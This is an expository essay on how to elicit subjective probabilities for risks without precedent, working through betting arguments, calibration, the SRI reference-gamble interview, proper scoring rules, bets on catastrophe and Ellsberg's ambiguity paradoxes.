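# Eliciting Subjective Probabilities for Unprecedented Risks

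## What a probability means when there is nothing to count

Elicitation means asking a person how likely an event is and recording the answer as a number from 0 to 1. The number is the person's subjective probability, which is how strongly they expect the event given what they know. Engineers, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and people who study AI risk use elicitation when they need a figure for something that has never happened, such as an accident in a type of reactor that nobody has run yet. Critics doubt that such figures measure anything. The dispute goes back at least a century, and much of it is about what "probability" means.

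We can compare two questions: how likely is a driver to have an accident in the coming year, and how likely is the first chemical plant of a new design to have a serious accident in its first year of operation?

An insurer can answer the question about the driver by counting. If 5,000 of its 100,000 policyholders had an accident last year (invented figures), the answer is 5%. That share is a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. The policyholders are the reference class, the cases the insurer chose as comparable. Much of risk analysis works this way. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the yearly risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million from terrorist attacks (for 1970 to 2007), 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes.

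The plant has never operated, so there is no accident record from which to calculate a rate. An engineer estimating the probability of an accident can still use the histories of the same types of valves and pumps in other plants, the temperature at which the reaction runs away, and the early troubles of other first-of-a-kind plants. But none of this evidence is a count of accidents at the new plant, so the engineer has to judge how relevant each piece is and combine the evidence into one estimate. A colleague with the same evidence may arrive at a different number.

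### Frequency and expectation

On the frequency view, a probability is a share of cases. The logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that probability "is nothing but that proportion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains why few philosophers are satisfied with this definition. A coin that nobody has tossed has no frequency of heads, so on Venn's view it has no probability of heads either, even though a coin that nobody has measured still has a diameter. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it affects elections, wars and many other events that people want to forecast.

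Later frequentists appealed to imaginary repetitions. On their view, the probability of heads is the share of heads there would be if the tossing went on for ever. Richard von Mises, who defended a view of this kind, accepted that the phrase "probability of death" then has no meaning when it refers to a single person. This limit matters little to an insurer with 100,000 customers, but it is a problem for the owner of the chemical plant, who has one plant and one decision to make.

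On the subjective view, a probability describes a person's expectation, so it can apply to anything that person is unsure of. The uncertainty can have two quite different sources. One is chance variation in the world. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and on the usual reading of the physics, studying the atom more closely would not improve that figure. The other is lack of knowledge. A student who knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which, may reasonably be 50% confident that it is a logical truth, though nothing about the formula is random.

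Most practical cases mix chance variation with lack of knowledge. Suppose a pocket holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads, and someone draws one blindly and tosses it. The probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. That figure is not a property of either coin, and looking at both sides of the drawn coin before the toss would change it to 0.5 or 1. For the plant, a valve that occasionally sticks is chance variation, while a side reaction that the designers may have overlooked is lack of knowledge. With more study, engineers can find out whether the side reaction exists, but not which day the valve will stick. The engineer's single number covers both, so a listener cannot tell from it how much reflects lack of knowledge.

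### Choosing what to count

Assigning a probability takes judgement even when there are records to count. The encyclopedia's example is a man who wonders how likely he is to live to 80. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the share who reach 80 presumably differs across most of these classes. The frequency view therefore gives him no single probability of reaching 80.

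The same problem arises with the driver. The insurer might count all drivers, only those of the same age, or only those of the same age with the same car in the same town. Drivers in a narrower class resemble this driver more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the driver, whose record over one year is again 0 or 1. The choice of period matters too. Most of the deaths behind the terrorism figure of 1 in 3.5 million occurred on one day, 11 September 2001, and an analyst who stopped counting in 2000 would have reported a far lower risk from an equally correct count.

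Some statisticians conclude that every event is unique under one description and ordinary under another. This view has some merit. The untried plant is the only one of its design, but it is also a chemical plant, a pressurised system and an industrial "first", and each of those classes has a history. The argument over whether AI catastrophe has any reference class is a sharper version of this dispute. Still, some classes are useless. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class made up of its author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half the members are under seven feet tall, but nobody would take that as evidence about the author's height. Explaining why the class is a bad one requires knowledge of people and towers that the count does not contain.

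Forecasting research has produced modest practical advice. Mellers and her co-authors belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a series of forecasting tournaments funded by the research wing of the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The project trained forecasters to look at several reference classes before considering anything specific to the event. This gives forecasters a starting point and a sense of how much it depends on the choice of class, but they still have to decide how far to move from it.

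### Prices for bets

If a subjective probability is a fact about a person, there should be some way to measure it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti tried to measure it using bets. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price, expressed as a fraction of the prize, at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Someone who considers 30 cents the fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains has a probability of 0.3 for rain.

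Prices of this kind must be consistent with each other, or a bookmaker can guarantee that the person who sets them loses money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, illustrates this with a person who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. If the person is the engineer and the statement is that the plant will have a serious accident in its first year, the engineer pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if there is an accident, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if there is none. Exactly one bet will pay, so the engineer spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses 2 cents whether or not there is an accident. The bookmaker needs no knowledge of the plant to make this profit. If the two prices had totaled less than $1, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from the engineer,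 who would again have been certain to lose money.

The argument also applies beyond an event and its opposite. Suppose the engineer gives 0.02 to an accident that starts with a fire, 0.02 to one that starts with a leak, and only 0.03 to one that starts either way. No accident can start both ways. A bookmaker sells the engineer the two separate bets for 4 cents in total and buys the combined bet for 3. The payouts cancel, so the engineer loses a cent whatever happens. In general, prices that break the rules of probability always allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules.

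Money is an awkward unit here, because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ramsey therefore worked from preferences. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it does not. Then the person's probability for X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is a measure, itself derived from the person's choices, of how much the person wants each outcome. If C is worth 0 to the person, B is worth 100 and A is worth 30, the probability is 0.3. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a fuller treatment in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms chooses as if guided by exactly one set of probabilities, though experiments have since found many people breaking one of the axioms.

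The sure-loss argument proves less than its more enthusiastic users have claimed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the engineer can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and might even meet a foolish one who takes the wrong side and hands over a sure gain. The problem with inconsistent probabilities is therefore a flaw in the engineer's own evaluations, not the loss of money. If those evaluations follow the engineer's probabilities, each bet looks fair on its own, but the bets cannot be fair together. It is worth asking experts to correct this defect.

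Removing inconsistencies from a set of probabilities does not make them accurate. An engineer who assigns 0.9 to an accident and 0.1 to no accident is consistent, and so is one who assigns 0.0001 and 0.9999. Consistency rules out certain combinations of answers but barely constrains any single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who, without breaking any rule of probability, assigns 0.999 to the proposition that a particular sentence rules the universe.

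Betting prices also work worst for the events that most concern risk analysts. The encyclopedia describes a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999, with a payout of a million pounds if he was right. It is hard to infer a probability from that bet, because he could not have spent the winnings. Rare events raise a smaller problem. If the prize is $1 and the smallest coin is a cent, a person cannot express the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A person with a vague opinion may also buy at one price and sell only at a much higher one, in which case no single number represents that opinion.

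### Knight and Keynes

Two economists thought the difficulty went deeper than the choice of a measuring device. One of them, Frank Knight, in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases like the driver's accident, where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known from calculation or past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases like the plant's accident, where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

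Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. The prospect of a European war is uncertain, and so are the price of copper in twenty years and the date when a new invention will become obsolete. For these, he held, science offers no basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." But people still have to act, he wrote, and they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, take current opinion to be well founded, and copy one another.

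Followers of Ramsey answer that somebody who opens a copper mine has in effect bet on the price of copper, and the terms of the bet reveal something about the owner's probability. Keynes could grant all of this, since he never denied that people act as if they had numbers. His claim was that the evidence does not support one number over another. The sure-loss argument gives no reason to reject that claim, because it rules out neither 0.9 nor 0.0001. Keynes's account of how people cope should also worry anyone who polls experts, because close agreement among experts is weak evidence if each is copying the others.

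The tournaments offer better evidence against the strong form of Keynes's claim. The Good Judgment Project gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions about leaders, negotiations, pandemics and economic shocks, many of them subjects where Keynes saw no basis for calculation. Mellers and colleagues, reporting on their own team, found that its combined forecasts fell on the right side of even odds 86% of the time. Accuracy dropped significantly when they rounded the answers of the best 2% of forecasters to the nearest 10 percentage points, so the finer differences were informative too. However, these questions resolved soon enough for a tournament to score them, and Keynes may still be right about his own example, the price of copper in twenty years.

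Stating probabilities as numbers also has a practical benefit, whoever is right about what they mean. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than they thought. The chiefs had already made a numerical judgement, but Kennedy did not see it because they gave him the phrase instead.

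### Three tests of a number

An analyst who has obtained a number can check it for consistency, for repeatability and for calibration.

The sure-loss argument is about consistency. The analyst tests for it by asking for the probability of the event and of its opposite, or of the whole and of its parts, and checking whether the answers add up. The test takes an afternoon and doesn't require knowing the outcome.

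Repeatability is agreement between elicitations. The analyst can test it by asking the same person again a month later, rewording the question, or asking a new panel. If the engineer says 1 in 1,000 in March and 1 in 20 in April, and has learned nothing in between, neither figure deserves much weight. A stable answer can still be wrong, just as bathroom scales can read three kilos too heavy every time.

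A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities they give, so about one in ten of the events they put at 10% should happen. Ramsey had a similar idea when he argued that a person's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should in general match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says 30% every morning is well calibrated, but their forecast does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

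Tournaments therefore use scores that also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so a perfect score is zero. Mellers and her co-authors give the example of a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power in Syria to the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of losing it. If he stayed, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. If he fell, it is 0.72. (The chapter prints 0.16 and 0.36, half of what its formula yields.) A single score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten of them not to happen, so the tournament organisers averaged scores over hundreds of questions.

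The first year of one plant happens only once, so there is no set of outcomes to average over. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of an accident that year at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and the year passes without one. The first engineer gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.9999, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 1.01. Both have Brier scores within 0.0002 of perfect, and an engineer who had called an accident impossible would have a perfect score.

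An accident would be more informative, since it favours the cautious engineer's estimate by 100 to 1. It would still not show that 1 in 100 was the right figure rather than 1 in 5, and even an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 happens sometimes. Waiting for more data is slow. If the plants are independent and equally risky, it takes about 3,000 accident-free plant-years to reject a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 at the conventional 5% level. For a catastrophe that would leave nobody to record it, the data can never be collected. Evidence about the calibration of such a number has to come from the same person's answers to other questions, and somebody then has to judge whether skill at those questions carries over to this one.

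## The reference gamble: urns, wheels and the elicitation interview

De Finetti's betting prices depend on both what a person expects and how they feel about money. A reference gamble separates the two by offering two bets with the same prize. One bet pays if the uncertain event happens, and the other pays with a known chance, such as the share of red balls in an urn. An interviewer changes that share until the person no longer cares which bet they hold, then records the final share as the person's probability for the event.

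Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built an interview around this comparison. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) presented the group's practice in an academic journal, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gave interviewers instructions for it. Their clients mostly wanted to know about sales, costs and budgets. The method works less well for rare catastrophes, and worst for those that would kill the person making the bet.

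### Two bets with the same prize

In the example of the new chemical plant, the expert is an engineer who knows the design. Event E is an unplanned shutdown of more than seven days in a row during the plant's first year. Bet 1 pays $100 if E happens, and Bet 2 pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. Each pays nothing otherwise. The draw takes place at the end of the year, so both bets pay on the same day.

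Suppose the urn starts with 5 red balls. The engineer prefers bet 1, because a shutdown seems more likely than drawing a red ball. With 80 red balls, the engineer prefers the urn. The interviewer then tries 20, and the engineer goes back to bet 1. At 40, the engineer prefers the urn again. At 30, the engineer cannot choose, so the interviewer records a probability of 0.30.

To see why, let u(100) be the value to the engineer of having the prize, u(0) the value of getting nothing, and p the share of red balls at which the engineer is indifferent. Indifference means that the two bets have equal expected value:

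P(E)·u(100) + (1 − P(E))·u(0) = p·u(100) + (1 − p)·u(0).

Collecting the terms on one side gives

(P(E) − p)·(u(100) − u(0)) = 0.

The engineer would rather have $100 than nothing, so the second bracket is not zero. The first bracket must therefore be zero, which means P(E) = p. The utility of money does not appear in this result, so engineers with the same belief stop at the same number of balls, whatever their wealth or attitude to risk. The prize need not be money. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001), a review of elicitation methods, gives an example in which the winner gets a two-week holiday and the loser gets a chocolate bar.

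The SRI interviewers preferred a probability wheel to an urn because their clients found it easier to picture. The wheel was a disc with a blue and an orange sector, whose relative sizes the interviewer could adjust. An orange sector of 108 degrees represents the same probability as 30 red balls in an urn of 100. The blue sector also shows the chance that the event will not happen.

The derivation needs some assumptions. The engineer has to choose by expected utility and must not mind unknown odds as such, which rules out ambiguity aversion. The prize must also be worth the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose a shutdown would cost the engineer their job, so that $100 would then be worth k times as much to them as it would in a normal year. If getting nothing counts as zero, the point of indifference moves to

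p = k·P(E) / (k·P(E) + 1 − P(E)).

With k = 1 this is P(E), as before. With k = 2, an engineer who believes the probability is 0.30 stops at 46 red balls, so the interviewer records about one and a half times the engineer's actual probability.

### Bets with money on both sides

An ordinary wager looks simpler. The engineer wins X if E happens and loses Y if it does not. If the engineer is indifferent between taking this bet and leaving it, and cares only about the average amount of money, then P(E)·X = (1 − P(E))·Y, and so

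P(E) = Y / (X + Y).

This is de Finetti's price again, with Y as the price and X + Y as the prize.

This formula gives the wrong answer for people who dislike risk. Suppose a person owns $1,000, and losing half of it would hurt them exactly as much as doubling it would please them. If they think E is as likely as not, they would risk $500 only for a chance to win at least $1,000. The formula turns those stakes into 500/1,500, or one third, although the person's probability is one half. With the urn, the same person would stop at 50 red balls.

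Comparing a bet with a sure sum has the same defect. In another of Renooij's examples, a cancer specialist chooses between a fixed amount of money and a lottery that pays $10,000 if a patient's tumour is longer than 6 cm and $1 otherwise. A cautious specialist will settle for less than the lottery is worth on average, so an analyst who calculates the probability from that amount will get one that is too low.

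### The interview

In about half of the SRI interviews, the conversation before the first bet took longer than the betting. A typical session lasted 30 to 90 minutes and had five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding (the group's word for getting the number) and verifying. Staël von Holstein and Matheson illustrate these stages with a disguised version of a real interview. The subject, whom they call Ed Smallcastle, works in marketing and has to estimate yearly sales of a new machine, THETA.

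The motivating stage deals with reasons an expert might have to give a number other than the honest one. Smallcastle is proud of having beaten his own sales estimates by a wide margin four years running, which tempts him to aim low, but he also wants the company to go ahead with THETA. The interviewer points out that nobody will treat his probability as a promise, and that too low an estimate could get the project cancelled. Experts may also want to hide their doubts because people in their position are supposed to know.

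During structuring, the interviewer and the subject define the quantity precisely enough that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification. A 1972 version of the SRI paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), uses the price of wheat as an example. The clairvoyant could not give "the price of wheat in 1974" without knowing the kind of wheat, the day and the exchange, but could give the closing price of durum wheat in Chicago on a named day. Structuring also brings out assumptions that the subject has not mentioned. Smallcastle's figures, for example, turn out to cover only sales of the machine for accounting and leave out all its other uses.

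Conditioning is meant to counter anchoring and availability. Anchoring means starting from a number that happens to be at hand and adjusting it too little. For a yes-or-no question, that number is often fifty-fifty. Availability means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The SRI authors thought people would tend to overestimate the chance of a reactor accident because its consequences are so easy to picture.

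They used the same exercise against both. The interviewer asks the subject to imagine looking back from a future in which an extreme outcome has occurred, and to explain how it happened. Smallcastle has said that the company could sell at most 2,000 machines a year. When asked to suppose that it has sold that many, he mentions a growing market, strong backing from management and the failure of competing magnetic devices. He already knew all this but had not been taking it into account.

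The exercise can bias an expert's estimate, because a coherent story makes its ending seem more likely even when the story depends on several unlikely steps. Staël von Holstein and Matheson list this as a separate bias and tell interviewers to ask for an equally good story with the opposite ending. This matters for unprecedented risks because, without past cases, an expert may have to rely mostly on stories. An interviewer who asks only how the disaster could happen will probably get a higher number than one who also asks how it could fail to happen.

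At this stage the interviewer also asks for the probability of a war within a month and within a year, because people sometimes give much the same answer to both, and points out the problem if the answers hardly differ. The interviewer then asks for the average of a reference class, so that one vivid piece of news does not determine the estimate. If nobody can think of a class, the subject imagines what a colleague who hadn't seen the latest news would say, and starts from that estimate.

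The interviewer uses the wheel for encoding, starting with a coloured sector that is obviously too small, then trying one that is obviously too large, and then narrowing the range between them. The two easy choices let the subject get used to the task. For a quantity such as sales, the interviewer repeats the procedure for five to ten values in no particular order, and never begins with the most likely value, because it would become an anchor. The interviewer plots the answers out of the subject's sight, because a subject who saw the plot might start giving answers that fit a smooth curve.

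In the verifying stage, the interviewer shows the subject what the answers imply. In one example from the manual, an expert's answers about how many tanks a country will have in use in five years imply a 27% chance of 400–600, a 17% chance of 600–1,000 and a 31% chance of 1,000–1,200. The middle range is twice as wide as its neighbours but less likely than either. This may be a mistake, or it may reflect the expert's belief that the tank will work either only in the desert or in the tropics as well, and that the size of the order depends on which. The interviewer then makes up pairs of bets that should be equally attractive. If the curve for THETA gives a 65% chance that sales will stay below 1,400, Smallcastle should find it hard to choose between betting on that and betting on orange on a wheel that is 65% orange.

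Verifying removes contradictions, but there is not much evidence that it brings the numbers closer to the truth. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) follow the psychologists Wallsten and Budescu in arguing that a person whose answers contradict each other cannot be systematically well calibrated. But an experiment that Wright and co-workers published in 1994 found no relation between how consistent people were and how well calibrated they were. For events so far off that nobody can check the forecast, Wright, Bolger and Rowe advise making the judgements coherent, because that is all an analyst can do.

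### Paying for honest answers

The wheel requires several choices to produce each number, while a scoring rule requires only one report and relies on payment to keep the expert honest. Suppose the engineer reports a probability r for the shutdown and will receive $100 at the end of the year, minus a penalty. The penalty is $100 × (1 − r)² if the shutdown happens and $100 × r² if it does not. This is the quadratic rule, and its penalty is proportional to the Brier score that the forecasting tournaments used.

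If the engineer's real probability is p, the expected penalty as a share of the $100 is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends on what the engineer believes, and no report can change it. The term (r − p)² is never negative and is zero only when r = p, so the engineer expects to lose least by reporting the honest figure. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. An engineer who believes the probability is 0.3 expects to lose $21 by reporting 0.3, $25 by reporting 0.1 and $30 by reporting 0.

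Not every sensible-looking rule has it. Suppose the penalty were simply the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − r if the shutdown happens and r if it does not. The expected penalty would be

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

For p = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is smallest when r = 0. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance of a shutdown would therefore do best to report a probability of zero.

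The quadratic rule pays in money, so dislike of risk can again distort the answer. An honest report of 0.3 pays the engineer $51 if the plant shuts down and $91 if it does not, or $79 on average. A report of 0.5 pays $75 either way. A cautious engineer might take the certain $75, and the analyst would record 0.5. One solution is to pay in chances instead of dollars, so that the engineer gets a 51% or a 91% chance of winning one fixed prize. The value of the prize then cancels as it does with the urn. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys how such payments have worked in experiments and treats incentives as a trade-off, not as something that always helps.

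For rare events, the incentive to report accurately almost disappears. An engineer who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but reports 0 loses an average of $100 × (0.001)², or one hundredth of a cent. No one will think hard to avoid that loss, and a larger prize helps only a little.

### Whether the methods agree

If a person has a settled probability, different ways of asking should produce the same number, but the SRI group often found that they did not. Many clients who preferred to state numbers directly later had little confidence in the first numbers they gave, so the group began with the wheel. Another SRI technique, splitting the range of possible values until the client would as soon bet on one part as on the other, tended to give ranges that were too narrow. The interviewers kept it for later in the session, as a check on the wheel. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective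 data* (2014), guidance from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, includes this technique, with an imaginary £10 as the stake.

These are consultants' impressions of their own clients. Experiments would be better evidence, but Renooij could find comparisons of the methods only for utilities, which measure how much people value an outcome. People gave significantly lower numbers when they marked a scale than when they chose between gambles, and lower numbers when they compared a gamble with a sure thing than when they compared it with another lottery. She also doubted that the wheel is as indirect as it seems, since an expert may realise that each choice depends on how much of the disc is coloured, and simply estimate that. Wright and colleagues report that 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

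The most striking results come from questions that fix the probability and ask for a range of values. E. C. Capen, whose 1976 paper Howard and Matheson reprint, gave local sections of the American society of petroleum engineers a ten-question quiz, with questions such as when St. Augustine, Florida, was founded, and collected more than 1,200 answer sheets. Some groups had to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer, and others ranges of which they were 90%, 50% or 30% sure. About 68% of the ranges missed the answer, whatever the instruction. The groups told to be 30% sure were therefore almost perfectly calibrated, but only by luck. People seem to have had one width of range in mind and to have used it regardless of how sure they were told to be.

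Warning people helped a bit. A section in New Orleans that knew about the earlier results still missed between five and six questions out of ten with its 90% ranges, when it should have missed one. Making people give both a 90% and a 50% range for the same question helped more. In Houston the 90% ranges then missed about four times in ten, though the 50% ranges got worse and missed more than seven times in ten. These were trivia questions, and an engineer may do better on a plant they know, though Capen didn't think so. He cited a group that lost money betting they would do well on the questions, even though they had seen them first.

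There is even less evidence on repeatability. Renooij mentions one expert who gave much the same answers a second time, after comparing each probability with those for related conditions. But Capen saw the same team estimate the cost of one project twice, a few months apart, and produce two distributions that did not overlap. He says that things had changed in the meantime, but the first distribution should have allowed for that.

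### One chance in a thousand

A probability of 1 in 1,000 takes up 0.36 degrees of a wheel. If the wheel is 30 cm across, that sector is just under a millimetre wide at the rim, and the sector for 1 in 10,000 is thinner than a sheet of paper. An expert cannot compare two such sectors by eye. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommended the wheel only for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

An urn of 10,000 balls works a little better. Ten red balls represent a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the expert can count them and compare ten with twenty. But the urn cannot show a probability between zero and 1 in 10,000, and few people have a good sense of what one red ball among 9,999 others means. People are good at judging proportions they can see. In a 1961 experiment described in Dstl's guidance, viewers looked for a few seconds at grids of 400 red and blue squares, and in this and similar studies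 the average guess was usually within 5% of the true share. The same guidance reports that people struggle with the extreme ends of a distribution, largely because they have nothing to compare such unlikely events with. A bigger urn can show smaller probabilities, but it does not give the expert anything to compare them with.

Familiar long shots might serve as reference events for very small probabilities. The SRI manual suggests ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024) and, for card players, a royal flush, which it puts at roughly 1 in 65,000. The true figure for five cards dealt from a full pack is about 1 in 650,000. If an expert had judged an accident to be exactly as likely as a royal flush, the analysis would have recorded a probability about ten times higher than the expert meant. If specialists in probability can make this error in print, an expert's sense of how rare a royal flush is may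 not be very reliable either.

People tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than they tell 0.01 from 0.001, so the SRI interviewers expected answers about rare events to be given as fractions. Interviewers also commonly ask people to imagine a large number of cases. Renooij describes how this failed with two Dutch cancer specialists, who often could not imagine 100 patients with the same combination of features because the disease was so rare in the Netherlands, and it is harder still to imagine 10,000 copies of a plant that nobody has yet run.

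An interviewer can also avoid small numbers by breaking the event into steps. If each of three steps has a 1 in 10 chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and every answer stays within the range of the wheel. But small errors multiply, so an expert who says 0.15 instead of 0.10 at each step produces a result more than three times the correct value. Wright and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which probabilities that researchers calculated from such parts were no better calibrated than those people gave for the whole.

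### Bets on the end of the world

If the event would kill the bettor, the method fails even when the probability is large. Like the man who bet on the 1999 eclipse, a winning bettor could not spend the prize. This makes k = 0 in the earlier formula, which then gives p = 0 whatever the bettor believes.

Betting on survival does not help. Suppose bet 1 pays if humanity survives the year, bet 2 pays if the ball is red, and both pay at the end of the year. The person can spend either prize only if humanity survives, and in that case bet 1 always wins. Nobody should therefore swap bet 1 for bet 2 unless every ball in the urn is red. The interviewer would record a 100% chance of survival even for someone who expects to die or has never thought about it.

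The problem goes away if the known chance leads to the same disaster as the unknown one. In a 1980 essay in the collection he edited with Matheson, Ronald Howard imagined a black pill that kills painlessly with a probability of, for example, 1 in 10,000, and asked whether a person should swallow it for $1,000. Howard knew the risk and wanted to find the price. An interviewer could instead leave out the money and ask whether the person would rather face the uncertain event or a pill with a stated chance of death. The badness of death would cancel out, just as the value of the prize does. For extinction, the pill would have to kill everyone, since many people think the end of humanity would be much worse than their own death. The choice would be hypothetical, so the person would lose nothing by answering carelessly.

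To put real money at stake, the believer in the catastrophe has to be paid first. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a public bet with this structure. The sceptic hands over a sum A now, and the believer pays back a larger sum R after T years if the world is still there. If the believer's probability of catastrophe is P, and i is the yearly rate at which they discount later money, the bet is exactly fair to them when

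A = (1 − P)·R / (1 + i)^T, which gives P = 1 − A(1 + i)^T / R.

Take invented figures of $100 now against $200 in ten years. The probability that these terms imply depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Yearly interest rate | Implied probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 7% | 2% |

Money doubles in ten years at an annual interest rate of just under 7.2%. A person who discounts the future faster than that should take the $100 even if they are certain that the world will survive. Accepting the bet therefore shows only that the believer's probability is no lower than the break-even probability at their own discount rate, and that the sceptic's is no higher than the break-even probability at theirs. If the believer discounts at 8% and the sceptic at 3%, both can profit from the bet while agreeing that the risk is zero.

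Ordinary credit makes the bet harder to interpret, because a bank loan also goes unrepaid if the world ends. At 5%, a bank loan of $100 costs $163 after ten years if the world survives and nothing if it does not. The loan is therefore better for the believer than the bet, whatever probability they assign to catastrophe. A believer who can get such a loan and still takes the bet has some other reason, such as wanting to make the point in public. A sceptic who discounts at 5% and sees a one-in-five chance that the believer will not pay should refuse the bet, even if they are sure that there will be no catastrophe.

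When the probability of catastrophe is small, the interest rate affects the fair repayment far more than the probability does. A 1-in-1,000 risk over the ten years raises the repayment on $100 at 5% interest from $162.89 to $163.05, about as much as raising the interest rate to 5.01% would.

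## Ellsberg's urns and the dislike of unknown odds

The reference gamble is accurate only if the engineer does not mind unknown odds. An engineer who does mind them will switch to the wheel too early, and the interviewer will record too low a probability.

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two sets of bets on coloured balls that reveal a preference for known odds. He argued that many reasonable people make choices in these bets that no set of probabilities can describe. People were troubled by what he called "ambiguity", which is uncertainty in which the odds themselves are unknown. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds that no belief about the odds can justify. Ellsberg noted that even plentiful evidence can be ambiguous if it is unreliable or if the experts contradict each other.

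### Two urns

One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn also contains 100 red and black balls, but the bettor doesn't know how many are red. The bettor draws one ball and wins $100 if it has the right colour.

People who have to draw from a particular urn, known or unknown, usually do not mind whether the prize is on red or black. When they can choose the urn, most prefer the known one, whichever color carries the prize.

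If these choices reflected probabilities, they would imply

P(red from known urn) > P(red from unknown urn), and

P(black from known urn) > P(black from unknown urn).

Each urn contains only red and black balls, so the two probabilities on the left add up to 1, and so do the two on the right. Adding the lines therefore gives 1 > 1. Suspecting that the unknown urn has few red balls does not remove the contradiction. A bettor with that suspicion has good reason to avoid the urn when the prize is on red, but should choose it when the prize is on black, because an urn with few red balls has many black ones.

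A small minority prefer the unknown urn both times, which leads to the same contradiction in reverse. Seeing a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made people a little less reluctant, but they would still pay much less to draw from it than from the known urn. Many also stayed with the known urn when Ellsberg cut it to 49 winning balls out of 100, giving up a percentage point of their chance of winning.

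Knight had considered almost the same comparison in 1921. He thought that a man who did not know the proportion of balls would, in practice, have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found the passage only after he had begun collecting answers, and he pointed out that the answers contradicted it. If Knight had been right, his distinction between risk and uncertainty would have made little difference to what people do.

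### Three colours in one urn

The other problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The bettor chooses between the first two bets in the table, and then between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
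| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer red to black in the first choice, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow in the second. Suppose that a person with these preferences has probabilities for the three colours and chooses the bet with the higher expected utility. The prizes are equal, as in a reference gamble, so the bet with the higher chance of winning must be the better one. The first choice therefore requires

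P(red) > P(black).

The second choice requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves

P(black) > P(red).

No probabilities satisfy both conditions. An interviewer who saw only the first choice would conclude that the person thinks red is more likely than black, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite.

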